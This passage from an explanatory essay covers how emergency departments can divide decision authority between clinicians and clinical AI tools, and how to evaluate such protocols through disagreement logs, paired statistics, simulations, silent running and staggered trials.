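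An English case shows how a court might divide responsibility between the doctor who asks and the one who checks. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority*, a junior doctor caring for a premature baby put a catheter into a vein instead of an artery. He asked a more senior doctor to check the X-ray, and the senior doctor missed the mistake. The Court of Appeal held the junior to the standard of his post, with no allowance for inexperience, but decided that he had met it by asking for help. It found the senior doctor negligent. (The House of Lords later ordered a new trial on whether the mistake had caused the baby's blindness.)

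A resident who calls the reviewer and reports everything she knows would have a similar defense. If she can't reach anyone, she has at least tried, and the hospital would have to explain why nobody answered.

A reviewer on the phone can't be legally required to feel the patient's abdomen, but she can be required to do what a competent doctor would do on such a call. That includes asking about recent bleeding before she approves a clot-dissolving drug, and opening the scan if she has access to it. If a four-minute login leaves her no time to look at the scan, it may be reasonable for her to decide without it, and the hospital would be responsible for the login delay.

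In the United States, EMTALA also requires hospitals to keep a list of on-call specialists, and federal rules require a listed specialist to come in person if the treating physician asks. Both the specialist and the hospital can face penalties if the specialist refuses. A protocol therefore can't let the specialist phone in instead when the treating physician has asked them to come.

The sample protocol covers a reviewer who decides and one who doesn't respond, but not one who doesn't know enough to choose. If she guesses, she takes on liability for a choice she had no basis to make. She should be able to say "I can't judge this without the scan", and the protocol should then treat the call as unanswered, so the decision returns to the attending while there is still time to treat the patient.

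## Finding out whether a protocol works

A protocol can name the right people and still lead to worse decisions than the arrangement it replaced. To find out whether it has, a department needs staff to record each disagreement as it happens, because nobody can reliably reconstruct afterward what the attending thought before she phoned anyone.

### The disagreement log

Suppose the neighbor has gone home and no second clinician can confirm that the woman from the kitchen floor was shaking. The attending therefore has to call the reviewer about the sepsis alert. An invented log entry might look like this:

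| What to log | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Clinician's first plan, and whether she had already seen the AI's output | Repeat the lactate and hold antibiotics; saw the alert first |
| AI's output and software version | Sepsis alert, version 2.1 |
| Times | Alert 2:14, stop 2:16, attending responds 2:17, reviewer answers 2:20, decision 2:26 |
| Decision holder | Reviewer |
| Reviewer's answer | Antibiotics, both before and after hearing the AI's output |
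| Action taken | Blood cultures, then antibiotics at 2:35 |
| Outcome | Cultures negative, home after four days |

Both plans have to go into the log before either changes. If the attending enters her first plan after the call, she may write down the plan she and the reviewer settled on, and the data won't show the disagreement. Software can store its own output automatically, and EU law will require many hospitals to keep such logs, but somebody has to enter the clinician's plan.

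A Dutch trial shows that a working emergency department can record physicians' judgments before showing them a computed risk. *Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED)* describes a design in which researchers ask the physician for a clinical impression of every patient, then show a computed risk of death within 31 days for a randomly chosen half. One of the questions is whether the physician would be surprised if the patient died within that time. According to ReachMD, a medical education site, the score predicted deaths well, but physicians changed the treatment plan for only one of the 644 patients whose score they saw. A hospital that logged only the score and the final treatment could not have told whether physicians agreed with the score or ignored it.

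The times matter because an alert may arrive too late to affect the decision. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023, when they used the model's first version. The median warning time before the onset of sepsis was zero minutes. An alert that fires after the attending has ordered antibiotics should not be logged as a case where the AI was right and she followed it.

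### Why the outcome doesn't show who was right

The woman in the example recovered after antibiotics, and her cultures were negative. The antibiotics may have cured an infection that the cultures missed, or she may have had a seizure and recovered without their help. Likewise, according to the earlier stroke figures, the clot-dissolving drug lets eight more patients in 100 walk independently, but nobody can tell which eight.

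The definition of an illness can also depend on the treatment. To count as a sepsis case in the study by Wong and colleagues, a patient needed signs of organ dysfunction, a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. If an attending ignores a correct alert and nobody treats the infection, the patient counts as not having had sepsis, and the attending appears to have been right. Giving in to a false alert can make the AI appear right, because the attending's orders help the patient meet the definition. Wong and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They found that sepsis rates stayed about the same after the new version arrived, which is somewhat reassuring, but all the hospitals already had alerts from the old version.

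A department's records can also miss errors involving patients who were sent home. Suppose attendings send home 100 patients with chest pain against the AI's advice, and ten of them have a heart problem. Four of the ten come back, three go to another hospital and three never see a doctor about it. The department's records show an error rate of 4% instead of 10%. To correct this, someone has to phone every patient after a fixed interval, including those who seem to have done well.

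Experts then have to judge each case from the whole record, preferably without knowing which plan was the AI's. *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults* describes such a review, in which ten clinicians each assessed 80 visits. They saw diagnoses and orders from one of two models or from the treating clinicians, and did not know which. Experts reviewing a protocol should judge separately which plan was better given what staff knew at the time and which turned out to be better. The first judgment is fairer to the attending, and the second is more useful for deciding whose plan to follow next time.

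### What 320 disagreements can show

Suppose a department logs 320 disagreements, which would take just under four weeks at the earlier rate of 12 a day. Experts later find that the clinician was right in 144, the AI in 112 and neither in 64.

It would be wrong to compare 144 out of 320 with 112 out of 320 as if they came from two separate groups of patients, because the clinician and the AI judged the same ones. A paired test (McNemar's test) uses only the 256 cases in which exactly one of them was right. If they were equally good, each would be right in about 128, give or take chance. The test statistic is the difference divided by the square root of the total:

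z = (144 − 112)/√(144 + 112) = 32/16 = 2.0

A gap at least this large would occur by chance about 4.6% of the time, which just passes the usual 5% threshold. If the experts switched a single case from the clinician to the AI, z would fall to 1.875 and the result would no longer pass. The clinician's share of the 256 cases is 56%, with a 95% confidence interval from 50% to 62%, so she could be anywhere from barely better than the AI to clearly better. Three months of data with the same proportions would narrow the interval to between 53% and 60%.

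The department can learn even less from small groups of patients. Suppose ten of the 256 patients were on dialysis, and the AI was right about seven of them and the clinicians about three. A split at least that uneven would happen about a third of the time if the AI and the clinicians were equally good.

The month's data also provide almost no information about rare deaths. If no patient died because of a wrong decision, the true rate could still be nearly 1%, or three deaths a month, since a department with that rate would have a month without any about 5% of the time. To reliably detect that a new protocol had halved a death rate of 1%, the department would need roughly 4,700 disagreements under each protocol, or a little over two years of data in total. Large trials have the same difficulty. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* reports a multicenter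 randomized trial in which alerts reduced cardiac deaths among patients with high-risk ECGs from 2.4% to 0.2%, but the confidence interval for the reduction ran from 44% to 99%.

The 64 cases in which neither the AI nor the clinician was right deserve a separate review. No rule about whose plan to follow would have helped those patients, but a reviewer who suggested a third plan might have.

### Simulated emergencies

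In a simulation, the department can plant a disagreement and know in advance whether the AI's advice is safe. For *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues put 38 intensive care doctors in a mock ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, first alone and then after seeing a recommendation. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves and made two of the six unsafe. They had first tested the cases on other doctors, who agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels, according to *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*.

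The doctors said they would stop the AI's plan, if a machine were about to carry it out, for 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The abstract gives 92% for the unsafe ones, but that figure includes cases where the doctor only asked for senior help. Festor and colleagues assumed that a senior doctor would have rejected the advice, so the extra nine points depend on a senior doctor being reachable and judging correctly. In one unsafe case per doctor, the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both juniors, gave in and accepted the unsafe plan.

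The experiment tested how doctors respond to a tool, but every doctor made the final decision, so it can't show whether another decision rule would work better. A department could reuse the design by giving half its teams the sample protocol and half the usual chain of command, with the same planted disagreements and a real phone. It could then measure how often each group reached the right treatment and how long that took.

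The simulation would also need time pressure, which Festor and colleagues' doctors did not have. In *Cognitive Overload by Algorithm* (Monzani, Barra and colleagues, 2026), 12 specialists managed a simulated diabetic emergency in a child while using a chatbot built on GPT-4, now an old model. They rated it −1.2 for efficiency and −1.1 for dependability on a scale from −3 to 3. They had to check and filter its long answers when they were busiest. A protocol that works without time pressure could fail in an emergency if it also adds work at those moments.

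### Silent running

In silent running, the software processes real patients' data but staff don't see its output. This gives the cleanest comparison of the software's judgments with the clinicians', because neither can influence the other. Before hiring any reviewers, a department can also use silent running to estimate how many disagreements to expect.

In the study by Wong and colleagues, the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model kept calculating scores in the background after the second version took over the alerts at four health systems, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients. With each version set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 7% to 14% of the patients flagged by the old version had sepsis, compared with 13% to 26% for the new one. The comparison is imperfect because only the new version could affect what clinicians did.

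Running a model silently can expose failures that tests on old data miss. *The silent trial* describes a model that reads kidney scans of infants. Its accuracy score fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50, no better than chance, when it ran silently on new patients. The patients' ages and the image format had changed, among other things. After the researchers corrected for these changes, the score recovered to between 0.85 and 0.91. There is little agreement on how to run such trials, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review that found no formal guidance.

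A department can apply several decision rules to the silent data and count how often each would have chosen the better plan. But this count assumes that staff would follow the rule and that the reviewer would answer. It also can't show how much delay the review would add, or whether an attending would change her mind when she saw the alert.

### Staggered introduction

Only real use can show those effects, but comparing results before and after a protocol is introduced is unreliable because hospitals are always changing other things. A stepped-wedge trial staggers the start across hospitals, ideally in random order, so that hospitals already using the protocol can be compared with those that have not yet started.

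Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, tested stroke software at four stroke centers around Houston. The software looks for a blocked large artery on a scan and alerts the team's phones. It received scans from all four centers from the beginning, but sent no alerts to a center until that center's start date. The centers started in random order, except that the academic hospital went last. Among 243 patients who had a clot removed mechanically, the procedure began 11.2 minutes sooner when the alerts were on than before (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2). The share of patients living independently after 90 days did not clearly differ.

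Deaths fell from 31% to 13%, far more than a saving of 11 minutes would suggest. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues could not fully explain the drop and suggest that differences between the patients may have contributed. The alerts also came with a messaging app and a way to view scans on a phone, so better communication may account for as much of the time saved as the AI does.

The trial shows that a package of software and messaging can speed up treatment. It doesn't show who should decide when the software and the neurologist disagree, because the centers did not vary that. Many studies of sepsis alerts have a related problem. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, nurses received the alerts and decided whether to involve a physician, which they did about 55% of the time. Patients died less often after the hospital introduced the model and the nurses'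 role, but it introduced both together, so nobody knows how much each contributed.

To test a protocol, researchers should choose hospitals that already have the same software and introduce only the protocol, in steps. The O'CAFÉ trial, which introduced a package of decision support and education in Kaiser Permanente emergency departments in Northern California over 22 months, suggests that this is practical. *Decision Support Intervention and Anticoagulation for Emergency Department Atrial Fibrillation* notes that training was easier to deliver in steps. Another option is to switch the intervention on and off, as *Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence* plans to do each month with fracture-detection software in British emergency departments. That suits software better than a protocol, because a nurse who has learned to stop a dangerous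 order will still know how after the protocol is switched off.

| | Simulated emergencies | Silent running | Staggered introduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published example | Festor and colleagues | Wong and colleagues | Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues |
| What it tested | Doctors' response to unsafe advice | Old and new versions of a tool | A tool with a messaging app |
| What it could show about a decision rule | Whether teams follow it and reach the right treatment in time | Which plan it would have chosen for real patients | Whether decisions and delays improve in practice |
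| What it would miss | How often such cases arise | Persuasion, delay and unanswered calls | Rare harms, unless the trial is very large |

### When results should change who decides

As in the hypothetical department, the total in the 320-case example can hide cases that call for a different rule, so a manager might be wrong to conclude from it that attendings should always have the last word. Suppose the reviewer had confirmed that the AI's output lacked an important fact in 90 of the 256 cases where exactly one side was right.

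| | Important fact confirmed | No such fact | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinician right | 75 | 69 | 144 |
| AI right | 15 | 97 | 112 |
| Total | 90 | 166 | 256 |

Always following the clinician gives 144 correct decisions. Following her when the fact is confirmed, and following the AI otherwise, gives 172. The sample protocol already separates confirmed facts from unconfirmed ones, so the department didn't choose this distinction to fit the data. If it had searched through 20 groupings for one that favored the AI, it would probably have found one by chance.

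The department should write down beforehand which groups it will compare, how many cases it needs and what result would change the rule. Duke University's health innovation institute similarly sets performance targets for new models, relative to standard practice, before development begins (*Accelerating health system innovation*). The number of cases should be fixed because a department that tested its growing total every month and acted on the first result to pass the 5% significance threshold would have about a 19% chance of a false finding within ten months.

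The target also has to account for differences in how much harm each kind of mistake does. If wrongly following the clinician did twice as much harm as wrongly following the AI, the AI's 112 correct decisions would count for more than the clinician's 144, and the evidence would favor giving the AI's plan more weight for that treatment.

A department can wait for a second batch of cases to confirm the first before giving either side more authority, but it shouldn't wait that long to withdraw authority after a serious failure. If a patient dies because a default made no exception for dialysis, that one case is enough to suspend the default, since the flaw is clear without statistics.

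### After a software update

An update can reverse the result even if it improves the software. Suppose a new version corrects 40 of the 144 cases in which only the clinician was right, and makes no new mistakes. Those 40 cases are no longer disagreements. In the remaining disagreements, the clinician is right in 104 and the AI in 112, so the old evidence no longer supports favoring the clinician.

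Thresholds don't carry over either. Wong and colleagues found that the score at which the new sepsis model caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another. A protocol that triggers a review at a score of 30 could catch a very different share of cases after an update or at another hospital. Changes outside the model, such as a new scan format or a different setting for silencing repeated alerts, also matter.

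A department can test a new version of the AI on the stored cases, using only the data available at the time of each disagreement. It can then run the new version alongside the old one without showing clinicians its output, and have experts review the patients for whom the two differ. Until the department has those results, the AI should lose any authority it was given because of the old version's record, and the protocol should return to the rule that applied before. This is harder with a chatbot whose supplier changes it without notice. If staff can't log which version they used, past results are a poor reason to give the chatbot any authority.

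Hospitals don't seem well prepared to find out whether a protocol works. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* lists weak plans for monitoring changes in performance as a persistent barrier. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how hospitals monitor, adapt or retire models in routine use.

Clinicians change too. Taylor, Sangal and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to reduce diagnostic errors in emergency medicine*, write that doctors diagnose better when they learn what happened to their patients and get relevant teaching. If a department shows attendings their own entries in the log, its earlier results may therefore become outdated. It should repeat the comparison at fixed intervals, even when the software stays the same.
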